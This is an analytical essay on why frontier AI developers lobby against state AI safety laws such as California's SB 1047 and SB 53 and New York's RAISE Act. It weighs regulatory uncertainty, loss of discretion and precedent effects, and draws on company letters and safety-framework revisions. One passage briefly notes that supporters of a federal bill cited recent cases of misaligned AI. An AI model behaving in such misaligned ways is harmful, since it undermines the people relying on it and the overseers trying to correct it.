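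Holburn (2012) compared renewable energy policy in Texas and Ontario. Texas wrote its renewable energy standard into law and left electricity regulation to a commission with some protection from politics. Legislators had proposed more than 25 bills to change or repeal the standard since 1999, and all had failed. Ontario set targets and prices through ministerial orders, and successive ministers changed policy repeatedly after 2003. In surveys, energy companies named this instability as a major reason investment in Ontario fell short. Texas and Ontario may also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the form of the rule mattered, but it suggests that firms may prefer a binding law to a flexible policy.

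Fighting a rule can prolong the uncertainty that firms complain about. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) lists American environmental rules that opponents challenged repeatedly in court, including the Clean Power Plan and limits on mercury from power plants. During such a lawsuit, a power company doesn't know whether it will need new equipment. Similarly, after SB 1047 was vetoed, AI developers had to wait another year to learn what California would require. Meanwhile, New York was writing a different law.

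A firm may still have good reason to fight the bill. If it would earn 110 on average under the bill but return to 150 without it, defeating the bill could be worth a year or two of extra uncertainty. But uncertainty alone is a reason to ask for a clearer rule, so a firm that wants the bill to fail however clearly legislators write it must have some other objection.

### Does policy uncertainty reduce investment?

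Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built a widely used index of policy uncertainty from articles in ten leading American newspapers. They counted articles that contained words about the economy, words about uncertainty, and at least one policy term such as "regulation", "Congress" or "White House". Students classified 12,000 articles by hand to check the method, and their results closely matched the computer's. The index jumped during close presidential elections, wars and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt ceiling.

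The economists then used data on more than 21,000 listed firms from 1985 to 2012 to see how investment changed with the index. They compared firms that depend heavily on sales to the federal government with firms that don't, which separates the effect of policy uncertainty from recessions and other events that affect all firms. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, a rise of that size was associated with a fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. The firm's yearly employment growth fell by 4.6 points, but its sales didn't clearly change. Option-value theory predicts this pattern, since hiring and building are expensive to reverse and selling existing products isn't.

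These results mostly concern uncertainty about whether the government will keep buying missiles or engineering services, which is quite different from uncertainty about what a safety law requires. Baker and colleagues made a separate index for financial regulation. When it rose, the share prices of financial firms became much more volatile, but the estimated fall in their investment was modest. The economists also warn that cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments change policy in response to economic trouble.

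Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied the rules in many American states that require electricity companies to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet that demand loses much of its value if the state later drops the requirement, and its owner can't cheaply move it elsewhere. Investors therefore have to guess whether the state will keep the requirement. Fabrizio used the states' records on an unrelated electricity reform as a sign of whether they would. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight of them later repealed those laws.

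In states that had never repealed a restructuring law, new renewable capacity rose from an average of 28 megawatts a year before the requirement to 204 afterwards, according to *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), a presentation of an earlier version of the research. In states that had repealed one, it rose from 45 to 108. After adjusting for electricity prices, politics and other differences between states, Fabrizio found a statistically significant increase only in the states without a repeal. The sample is small, at 49 states, and a past repeal is only an indirect measure of what investors feared. But the gap is large, and Fabrizio found no sign that the states with a repeal had been different in ways that would explain it.

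The wind companies benefited from the rule and worried that it would disappear. Fabrizio's study is therefore good evidence that firms invest less when they don't trust a policy to last, but not that they fight vague rules.

In *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, Kalmenovitz (2023) estimated what each company spends to comply with all federal paperwork requirements. Companies with heavier burdens invested less, hired fewer people and lobbied more, and these effects were particularly strong among companies with irreversible investment opportunities. This fits the theory well, because it isn't obvious why irreversibility would make a difference if paperwork mattered only for the hours it takes. However, Kalmenovitz measured the cost of paperwork, not uncertainty, and companies that lobby more don't necessarily oppose regulation more.

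*Measuring the Cost of Regulation*, by Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang, measures companies' exposure to regulation from what executives and analysts discussed on earnings calls. More exposed companies grew more slowly and were less profitable. Compliance risk contributed more to this than the operational cost of regulation did. This is some of the most direct evidence that the work of complying isn't the main way regulation hurts firms. The effects were smaller for large companies, though, so the result is harder to apply to companies like Google.

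The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* reports on a similar study by the accounting researchers Daphne Armstrong, Stephen Glaeser and Jeffrey Hoopes, who measured companies' exposure to federal agencies by counting the sentences about those agencies in annual reports. Companies in the top quarter for exposure were 1.35% less profitable than similar companies in the bottom quarter. Donald Trump campaigned on less regulation, and the day after his unexpected election in 2016, the shares of the more exposed companies did significantly better than those of other companies. Investors evidently expected these companies to gain from weaker agencies, but the share prices can't show whether investors expected less uncertainty, less paperwork or more lenient rules.

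### Was SB 1047 too vague?

Some of the complaints about SB 1047 fit the theory closely. An early version of the bill would have required developers to state under penalty of perjury, before training a model, whether it could have hazardous capabilities. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) quotes Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, who asked how a developer could know that its reading of a future risk would match that of "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years". Lengerich added that there was no case law to go by.

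In August 2024, lawmakers removed the threat of perjury and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Senator Wiener defended the new phrase as a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Critics replied that nobody knew what it meant for AI. Both had a point. Drivers have a fair idea of what reasonable care requires because courts have decided a great many car crash cases. In 2024, no court had decided what care a company must take when it trains a frontier model, so developers would have had to guess until one did, possibly with large damages at stake.

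Bloomberg Law also reported the sponsors' answer. Wiener said the bill covered only the biggest companies and the most powerful models. Ari Kagan, a consultant who worked with Wiener on the bill, said enforcement would be very light, because only the attorney general could seek penalties and would have time for only the most important cases. Light enforcement lowers the chance of a bad outcome, but a developer planning a large investment can't rely on a future attorney general being too busy to sue.

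The AI Alliance, a coalition that included Meta, IBM and many start-ups, objected more specifically in an open letter that the bill would have held a company partly responsible for what other people do with a model it publishes, even though the company has little or no control over them. As the theory predicts, this objection came from developers whose releases are hardest to undo. Wiener promised amendments, including one to exempt open models from the shutdown requirement.

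The argument is much weaker against the laws that passed. Waiting has value only if bad news would change the company's decision. Under SB 53, a violation costs at most $1 million. In the earlier example, if the strict reading of the law put the company in violation five times, the product would still pay $145 million after the fines. The company would therefore invest under either reading and has no reason to wait. The vagueness costs it an expected $2.5 million, so a campaign that lowered the bill's chances by five percentage points would be worth only $125,000.

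Uncertainty can cost a firm more when a rule could keep its product off the market. The RAISE Act's 2025 draft would have banned unreasonably risky models, and a developer that misjudged what "unreasonably" meant could have lost the whole return on its investment. The final act has no such ban, though the new state office's power to write rules leaves some uncertainty.

### Meta and the European code

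In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. The code sets out how a company can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, including those on safety, transparency and copyright. Meta announced it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required.

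The complaint about uncertainty is puzzling, because the Commission offered the code as a way to reduce it. A company that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the act. One that refuses has the same legal duties but must find another way to show compliance, at the risk of fines that rise with its worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed, though Google criticised parts of the code when it did.

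Meta may have thought that signing would create new doubts, such as whether officials would hold it to promises that the act itself didn't require. It was known for publishing its models' weights, so it also had more reason than most companies to worry about commitments that would be hard to keep after a release. But the French company Mistral, which also publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the code. Kaplan's other complaint, that the code demanded too much, therefore probably explains more of Meta's decision than uncertainty does.

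### Who should bear the uncertainty?

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulators should start with broad principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, and move towards specific rules over time. They accept that specific rules would give developers more certainty and be easier to enforce. But they think detailed rules written today would soon be out of date, because safety methods are new and regulators know less about them than developers do. Their recommendation rests partly on the assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they note that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more specific rules.

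The assumption is plausible in that these companies can afford good lawyers and survive a costly mistake. Calomiris and colleagues found that regulation does less damage to larger firms, which also supports it. A small developer that relied entirely on one model might not recover from an unexpected ruling.

However, a company that can survive a loss still has a reason to avoid it. The company in the example loses 27.3 or 40 however rich it is, because neither figure depends on its being short of money or afraid of risk. Bernanke made the same point about investors, who can have reason to wait even if they enjoy taking risks. A frontier developer could be the right party to bear the uncertainty and still find it worthwhile to lobby against the rule that creates it.

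Unlike the company in the example, frontier developers can influence how officials read the rule. When a law asks for reasonable care and no court has defined it, officials are likely to look at what leading developers already do. A developer with a detailed safety framework can therefore help set the standard officials will later judge it by, while a competitor that has published little has to guess what that standard will be.

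## What does a firm lose when a rule limits its discretion?

A firm may object to a rule even when it knows exactly what the rule means. Suppose a city lets restaurants choose their closing times but requires an official's consent to any change. The form takes ten minutes to fill in. But an owner who wants to stay open late for a football final has to ask, and the official may refuse or reply after the match. Losing that discretion could cost the owner a night's profit, which is far more than the cost of filling in the form.

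### The right to decide what nobody foresaw

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why such freedom is valuable. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). No contract can cover every situation, so someone has to decide what to do in the rest. Grossman and Hart called this power the residual right of control, and argued that owning an asset means having this power over it.

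Suppose a restaurant's lease doesn't mention roof terraces, so the landlord decides whether to allow one. A terrace would bring in $100,000, but the restaurant must first spend $60,000 on plans and equipment that are useless anywhere else. Once the restaurant has spent the money, the landlord can demand half of the $100,000 in return for consent. The restaurant would end up $10,000 worse off, so it never starts. If it owned the building, it would make $40,000. The right to decide is therefore worth $40,000 to the restaurant, even though the landlord would never have refused.

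A regulation can move this kind of control from a company to the state. Legislators can't foresee every case either, so they often write a general duty and let an agency or a court decide what it requires. An honest regulator is less dangerous than the landlord because it won't demand a share of the profits, but without a share it also has less reason to say yes. An official gains little from approving a product and may be blamed if it does harm, so the official may block one that would benefit nearly everyone. A rule that only sets a number, such as a speed limit, moves much less control, because drivers don't need anyone's permission.

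### How a promise can cost $50 million a year

Suppose the law makes an AI developer publish a promise to finish certain safety tests before each launch, and then makes it keep the promise. Writing the promise takes a lawyer a few days. Each year, though, there is a 10% chance that the tests will delay a launch by a month, which would cost the company $500 million. The expected cost is

0.10 × $500 million = $50 million a year

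At that price, the hypothetical $1 million lobbying campaign from the earlier examples would pay for itself within a year.

These numbers are invented, and the real loss could be much smaller. If most customers wait for the new model, the company might lose only a tenth of the $500 million. It might also have waited in half the cases anyway, to avoid releasing an unsafe product. With both adjustments, the promise costs $2.5 million a year, or $25 million over ten years. That is still about 15 times the highest estimate of the paperwork costs under the RAISE Act's 2025 draft over the same period.

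As with a vague rule, a delay hurts a firm most when its competitors don't have to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), discusses a six-week delay the company had imposed on itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that the delay was "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

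The example also assumes a binding promise, whereas SB 53 usually lets a company get out of one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, points out that a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The developer must explain the change, which may be embarrassing but would hurt it less than losing a month of sales. The loss of discretion therefore better explains opposition to SB 1047, or to New York's original ban on unreasonably risky models, than opposition to SB 53.

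### Distrust of officials

Executives may value control for reasons other than expected profit. In *Why Businessmen Distrust Their State* (1978), the political scientist David Vogel asked why American executives were so suspicious of a government whose policies had usually favoured them. His answer was mainly historical. In countries such as France, Germany and Japan, a strong civil service existed before large-scale industry and helped to build it, so executives learned to treat officials as partners. Large American companies grew up before the federal government had much of a bureaucracy. Their managers believed they had succeeded without the state, although tariffs and land grants had helped them, and they saw its later growth as a threat to their authority.

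If Vogel is right, American executives will resist giving officials new powers even when the first use of those powers would benefit business. This attitude is hard to distinguish from a reasonable fear of what the officials might do next. Vogel's history also fits the technology industry imperfectly, since several frontier developers have asked for regulation.

*Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, gives executives a more practical reason for distrust. It examines how American inspectors enforced the protective laws of the 1960s and 1970s. Reformers had worried that inspectors would grow too friendly with companies, so legislators wrote detailed rules that left inspectors little freedom to overlook a harmless violation. But a rule that makes sense for most factories can be pointless in a particular one, and then neither the company nor the inspector has much discretion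 to depart from it. When inspectors enforce such a rule anyway, Bardach and Kagan argued, careful companies become resentful, share less information and do only what the rule demands.

A small lapse at Anthropic shows how this could happen with AI. The company's first safety framework required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late, and that the extra time produced better tests. In response, the company extended the interval to six months. An inspector who applied the rule strictly would have had to record a violation. But a company that can double the time it allows itself after missing a deadline isn't under much pressure to meet the next one.

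### What Anthropic wanted from SB 1047

Anthropic (2024) gave an unusually detailed account of how a developer thinks about control in a letter to a California legislative committee on 23 July 2024. The company said it would support SB 1047 if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes, but not as the bill stood. It had already applied its own safety framework to two major product launches, and it called this a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill.

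Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue for large penalties over inadequate precautions before any damage had occurred. The bill required developers to run tests that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and to consider guidance that state agencies hadn't written yet. Anthropic thought pre-harm enforcement might suit a mature industry with established methods, but researchers were still working out how to make AI safe. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own framework, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about which precautions work.

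Anthropic also objected to the bill's new agency, the Frontier Model Division. It described the agency's mandate as broad but vague and noted that its staff would have no direct experience of building frontier models. Anthropic wrote that many people reasonably worried the division could do damage "depending on its opinions or political agenda". This is close to Grossman and Hart's point, because Anthropic didn't want the division to have the power to decide, even though it didn't know of any particular bad decision the division would make.

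Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they would choose what went into it. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to publish or follow its framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the framework's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor framework had contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused its model.

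The AI Alliance had objected to this responsibility for other people's misuse. Anthropic was willing to accept it in return for more freedom beforehand, probably because a company that runs its models on its own servers can do more to prevent misuse than one that publishes the weights.

Accepting liability for catastrophes may also be a smaller concession than it seems. Catastrophes are rare, and one that killed thousands of people could bankrupt a developer before it had paid for all the damage. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of damages deters a company less if the harm could exceed everything it owns, and he considered this one of the main arguments for regulating safety in advance.

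Many of Anthropic's smaller requests also concerned control. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, so that staff could deal with the incident first. It asked that courts be able to order a developer to lock away a dangerous model's weights but not to delete them, because deletion would permanently destroy a very expensive asset. It also wanted to drop rules on pricing and on checking the identity of cloud-computing customers, which it considered irrelevant to catastrophes or duplicates of federal requirements.

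In August, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic then wrote in a second letter that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 later came even closer to the July proposal, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who judges whether precautions are good enough? | Can the developer change its commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | The developer | Yes, whenever it likes |
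| SB 53 | The developer | Yes, but it must publish and explain material changes |
| Anthropic's July 2024 proposal | The developer, and a court after a catastrophe | Yes |
| SB 1047 in July 2024 | The attorney general and the courts, with guidance from a new agency | Only if the new version still meets the state's standard |

### How developers have used their freedom

Developers have both loosened and tightened their voluntary frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the revised version as stronger, and the revision did add new reports on safeguards. But Fortune (2025) drew attention to a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder notes that OpenAI could do this only if the overall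 level of risk did not rise. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

Anthropic narrowed its framework the following month. Its stricter security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees wasn't the main danger at that level of capability. That may be correct, but the company made the change in the same month it first put the standard into effect.

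A bigger change came in February 2026. The old policy had committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version dropped that commitment and turned some demanding security measures into recommendations for the whole industry, though it didn't lower any existing protections. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also thought some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

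Competition was another reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is in such a situation. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

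Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In November the company went well beyond its written commitments. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and decided to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

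Within one year, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and later chose to slow down. At the invented rate of $500 million a month, delaying a launch by six weeks would cost about $700 million. A company willing to bear such costs voluntarily could still object to a law that imposed them, because it would want to choose when a delay was worthwhile. The public can't rely on voluntary delays as it could on legally required ones, because the company might decide differently next time.

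Both companies have also separated their voluntary policies from the documents they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May, publishing a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU alongside its Preparedness Framework. Convenience may be part of the reason, because the laws define risks differently from the companies. But keeping the documents separate also lets a developer set itself ambitious goals that a regulator can't enforce. This separation is some of the better evidence that developers value discretion, because it shows how they organise their own promises and not just what they tell legislators.

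### Control over information

Companies also use discretion when they choose what to reveal about their products. A company that keeps a fact secret can still publish it later, but it can't make the fact secret again once competitors have read it. A disclosure rule can therefore take away a valuable choice, even if the disclosure takes only an afternoon to write.

Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument when it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, a state law on training data that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post high-level summaries of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have released since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that datasets are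 "valuable precisely because they are not public". Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company accused the state of violating constitutional protections for property, free speech and due process, and of giving competitors a roadmap.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but for a suspension a company must show that it is likely to win. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. This is a serious weakness in xAI's argument, because courts often let companies submit trade secrets confidentially,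 so xAI should have been able to show how a high-level summary would expose a particular one.

xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) gives 15 May as the date of its opening brief. California replied in July that the law only makes companies give consumers factual information about a product, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

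A federal lawsuit and an appeal almost certainly cost more than writing the summaries, so xAI must expect to lose something other than staff time. Secrecy may not be its only concern. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains that developers must also state whether their datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, which could interest people considering a lawsuit.

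### Limiting discretion on purpose

Supporters of these laws can reply that the laws are meant to limit companies' discretion. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Alex Bores said that AI companies had not kept to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He wanted a "countervailing force" to the strong incentive to take shortcuts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, made a similar argument about information when it supported California against xAI. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes large developers as gatekeepers of knowledge about their systems and argues that transparency laws can break their monopoly on that knowledge.

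The reply is convincing for the $50 million example. The promise to run tests is expensive only when the company would rather launch without finishing them, and the law exists for those occasions. The company's loss is real and may explain its lobbying, but it doesn't show that the law is bad. Judging the law also requires knowing how much harm the tests prevent.

Fixed rules can still make AI less safe if they require the wrong precautions. Anthropic warned in its 2024 letter that California might end up "locking the industry in" to poor practices, and the history of its own policy gives the warning some support. The 2023 version required tests every three months and specified how much computing power to spend on them. Anthropic later concluded that the short interval made its staff test often rather than well, and that specific methods soon go out of date. A law that copied the 2023 policy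 would have kept both requirements until legislators changed them. However, this evidence comes from the company that wanted the flexibility, and the same flexibility allowed it to drop its promise to pause.

Americans for Responsible Innovation shares the concern about outdated rules, even though it wants much stricter ones. It proposes that Congress let an agency set and update standards. That would solve the problem of fixed rules by giving officials the sort of power Anthropic opposed in 2024. Amodei has since moved somewhat towards this position, and the November 2026 essay calls for federal legislation that includes audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

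Someone has to decide what a safety law requires when the technology changes, and whoever decides will sometimes be wrong. California mostly leaves the decision to developers, while New York's new office can decide more itself by writing further rules.

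## Does a cheap rule make a costly one more likely?

A firm that could easily follow a rule may still oppose it because it could lead to a costlier one. Printing calorie counts on a menu takes a restaurant owner an afternoon. But an owner who expects the city to use those counts later to tax fatty food has a reason to oppose the requirement, even though nobody has proposed the tax yet.

A rule's precedent effect is the change it makes to the chance and severity of later rules. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh described several ordinary ways in which passing law A can change whether people want law B. As Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), a slippery-slope argument is a claim that the first step makes the second more likely, not inevitable. Such an argument can therefore be sound even though a legislature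 can always stop after passing a mild law, which is the reason lobbyists often hear for why slippery slopes are a fallacy.

### How one law leads to another

A first law can make a second one easier to adopt. Suppose a city puts cameras on its street corners to help the police catch muggers. Voters might have refused to pay for an entire system that tracks people by their faces, but once the cameras are up, the city only has to buy the software. Safety frameworks can have a similar effect. Before SB 53, a legislature that wanted audits of AI developers would first have had to decide what the auditors should check. Now that large developers must publish a framework, a legislature can require audits of whether they follow it, as Illinois did.

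A law can also change what people believe. Volokh's post *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that some people take a law's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are sound. They may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Campaigners sometimes count on this. The blog quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to disarm the public and called the American ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic". He valued the ban because it would get people used to stricter measures.

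Some laws shift political power. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of a change in who may vote, since the new voters may support further changes. An audit requirement could have a similar but smaller effect, because firms that earn fees from audits in Illinois will have a reason to lobby for similar requirements elsewhere. A victory can also make a movement look strong, so legislators expect it to win again and join it.

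Other laws are hard to administer as written, a problem that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes. SB 53 may be one of them, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks but gives the attorney general few ways to check whether they do. Legislators frustrated by this can either drop the requirement or have auditors check compliance.

A rule can also get stricter or spread to other states without another vote in the state that passed it. If the law creates an agency that can write rules, officials can tighten the duties themselves. New York's new office has this power, though it might loosen the duties instead, since Peltzman observed that industries gain influence once an agency exists. Other states can copy the text, as Illinois did with California's and New York's definitions, and text that one governor has already signed is easier to defend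 than a new bill.

### Putting a number on the precedent effect

If a stricter law would cost a firm L, the precedent effect of a mild law on that firm is

(p₁ − p₀) × L

where p₁ is the chance of the stricter law if the mild one passes, and p₀ is its chance if the mild one fails.

Suppose a strict AI law would cost a developer $1 billion in delayed products, and passing a mild law raises the strict law's chance of passing from 10% to 13% (all invented numbers). The precedent effect is 0.03 × $1 billion, or $30 million. The $1 million lobbying campaign in the earlier examples became worthwhile at a loss of $20 million, so a rise of two percentage points would justify it. Nobody can measure the odds of future legislation that precisely, so a developer can sincerely believe that a harmless law will cost it tens of millions of dollars, and its critics can't prove it wrong.

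A mild law can also make the strict one less likely. If voters want something done about AI and a mild law satisfies most of them, the chance of the strict law might fall from 20% to 12%. The mild law would then save the developer an expected $80 million, far more than the paperwork costs, so the developer should support it.

A mild law can make a second law more likely and still reduce a developer's expected loss, if it also makes the second law less costly. The precedent effect is p₁L₁ − p₀L₀, where p₁ and L₁ are the second law's probability and cost if the mild law passes, and p₀ and L₀ are its probability and cost otherwise. Suppose the mild law raises the chance of a second law from 20% to 40%, but legislators copy the mild text, so the second law costs the developer $300 million instead of $1 billion. The expected loss falls from $200 million to $120 million.

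### Two cases from tobacco

In 1993, the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a rule on cigarette vending machines. Its vice-chairwoman said there was no slippery slope towards a ban on smoking in public places, because the commission only wanted to keep minors away from the machines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* cites this assurance alongside a report that in 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns.

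Princeton's commission later banned smoking, which its vice-chairwoman had said it wouldn't do, but it might well have done so without the earlier rule on vending machines. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in 1993, and California had already banned smoking in restaurants and then bars.

Cigarette labels show how a mild rule can hold back a stricter one. In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have required both packets and advertisements to warn that smoking may cause death. Congress passed a weaker law in 1965. It required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", but barred the commission and the states from requiring any warning in advertisements until the middle of 1969.

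The mild law gave cigarette companies about four years before Congress strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. It delayed stricter rules mainly by forbidding them, so the delay is weak evidence that a label alone would have satisfied the public.

### From the SB 1047 veto to the Illinois audits

The first of the state AI bills, SB 1047, was also the most demanding. After its veto, lawmakers started again with SB 53, which had much lighter duties. New York then added an office that can write rules, and Illinois brought back the yearly audits that SB 1047 would have required.

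New York's part in this apparent slippery slope is evidence against one. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the Californian law can't have caused that vote. SB 53 then gave Governor Hochul a milder text to work from. Her amendments brought the RAISE Act close to it, with much lower fines and no ban on unreasonably risky models. Industry lobbying might have achieved some of this anyway, but SB 53, the first of the two laws to take effect, probably made the RAISE Act cheaper for developers.

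Illinois is a better example of one law making the next easier to pass. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, the bill built on the California and New York laws and passed almost unanimously. Its audit depends on documents that the earlier laws had made standard. Analysts already saw it as a step towards greater accountability. Illinois legislators might have passed some AI law without those earlier laws to copy, but it is hard to imagine them passing an untried text so quickly and almost unanimously.

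Better models and alarming incidents might instead explain the whole sequence. They don't explain the Illinois bill very well, because it was on Governor Pritzker's desk by mid-June, before several of the incidents that later drove the federal debate. They explain Congress much better. When supporters praised a federal bill in late July, some cited recent cases of misaligned AI, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. By September, senators were discussing a power to block the release of dangerous models, though no mild federal law had come first. None of the three state laws contains that power.

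Earlier laws therefore seem to have influenced the wording of later laws more than the demand for them. If a developer had defeated SB 53, Congress would probably still have been worried about its models in 2026, and legislators would have had no mild law to copy.

### What OpenAI objected to

OpenAI hardly mentions what compliance would cost the company in its letters about state law. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 and argued that frontier models should be a federal matter. Its main reason was national security. It wrote that federal agencies have the technical staff and intelligence to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states competing with them for scarce experts would weaken everyone's efforts. It also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and help China, and that companies might leave California.

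Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He is nearly right. The letter mentions the bill's safety protocols, the attorney general's role and a new state board, but OpenAI objects to a state being in charge of them, not to what they would require. That objection would apply to a state law however little it cost to follow.

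Wiener also agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted it would. He said California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. The federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in its letter supported a safety institute, research resources and AI education, and as OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to do anything.

A year later, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI instead asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had already committed to both. The proposal would have saved OpenAI some duplicate work but left California with little to enforce, because a company can usually withdraw from a voluntary agreement with a federal agency, and only European officials can enforce European duties.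 The final SB 53 grants a narrow version of the request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which had made housing much harder to build because legislators hadn't understood its wider effects. The act is a good example of a rule whose scope grew. Many people first took it to cover only the government's own projects. In 1972, California's supreme court applied it to private projects that need a permit, and legislators then wrote that reading into the law. Opponents of new housing could sue under the act to delay construction. The comparison with SB 53 is weaker than it looks, though, because only the attorney general, not neighbours or rivals, can seek SB 53's penalties for safety violations.

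By July 2026 OpenAI had accepted all three state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California for its disclosure rules, New York for showing that other states could adopt them, and Illinois for its audits. He called this "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard. But he argued that states should stop at those shared elements or risk "policy creep", and that they should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

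So OpenAI had accepted frameworks, incident reports and audits, which account for most of the direct cost, and was objecting to whatever rules might come next. The precedent effect explains this well, but a simpler explanation is that companies tend to accept laws they have failed to stop. OpenAI also asked for stricter law in August and September 2026, which a company that only feared stricter rules would be unlikely to do.

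### How much would a patchwork cost?

The highest estimate of the RAISE Act's paperwork cost was $1.7 million per developer over ten years. If all 50 states passed such a law and each required entirely separate work, the total would be $85 million per developer, enough to justify a serious lobbying campaign. If the laws were similar enough that each additional state added only 10% of the original work, the total would be about $10 million. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger against states that write different laws than against states that copy one another, as these three mostly have.

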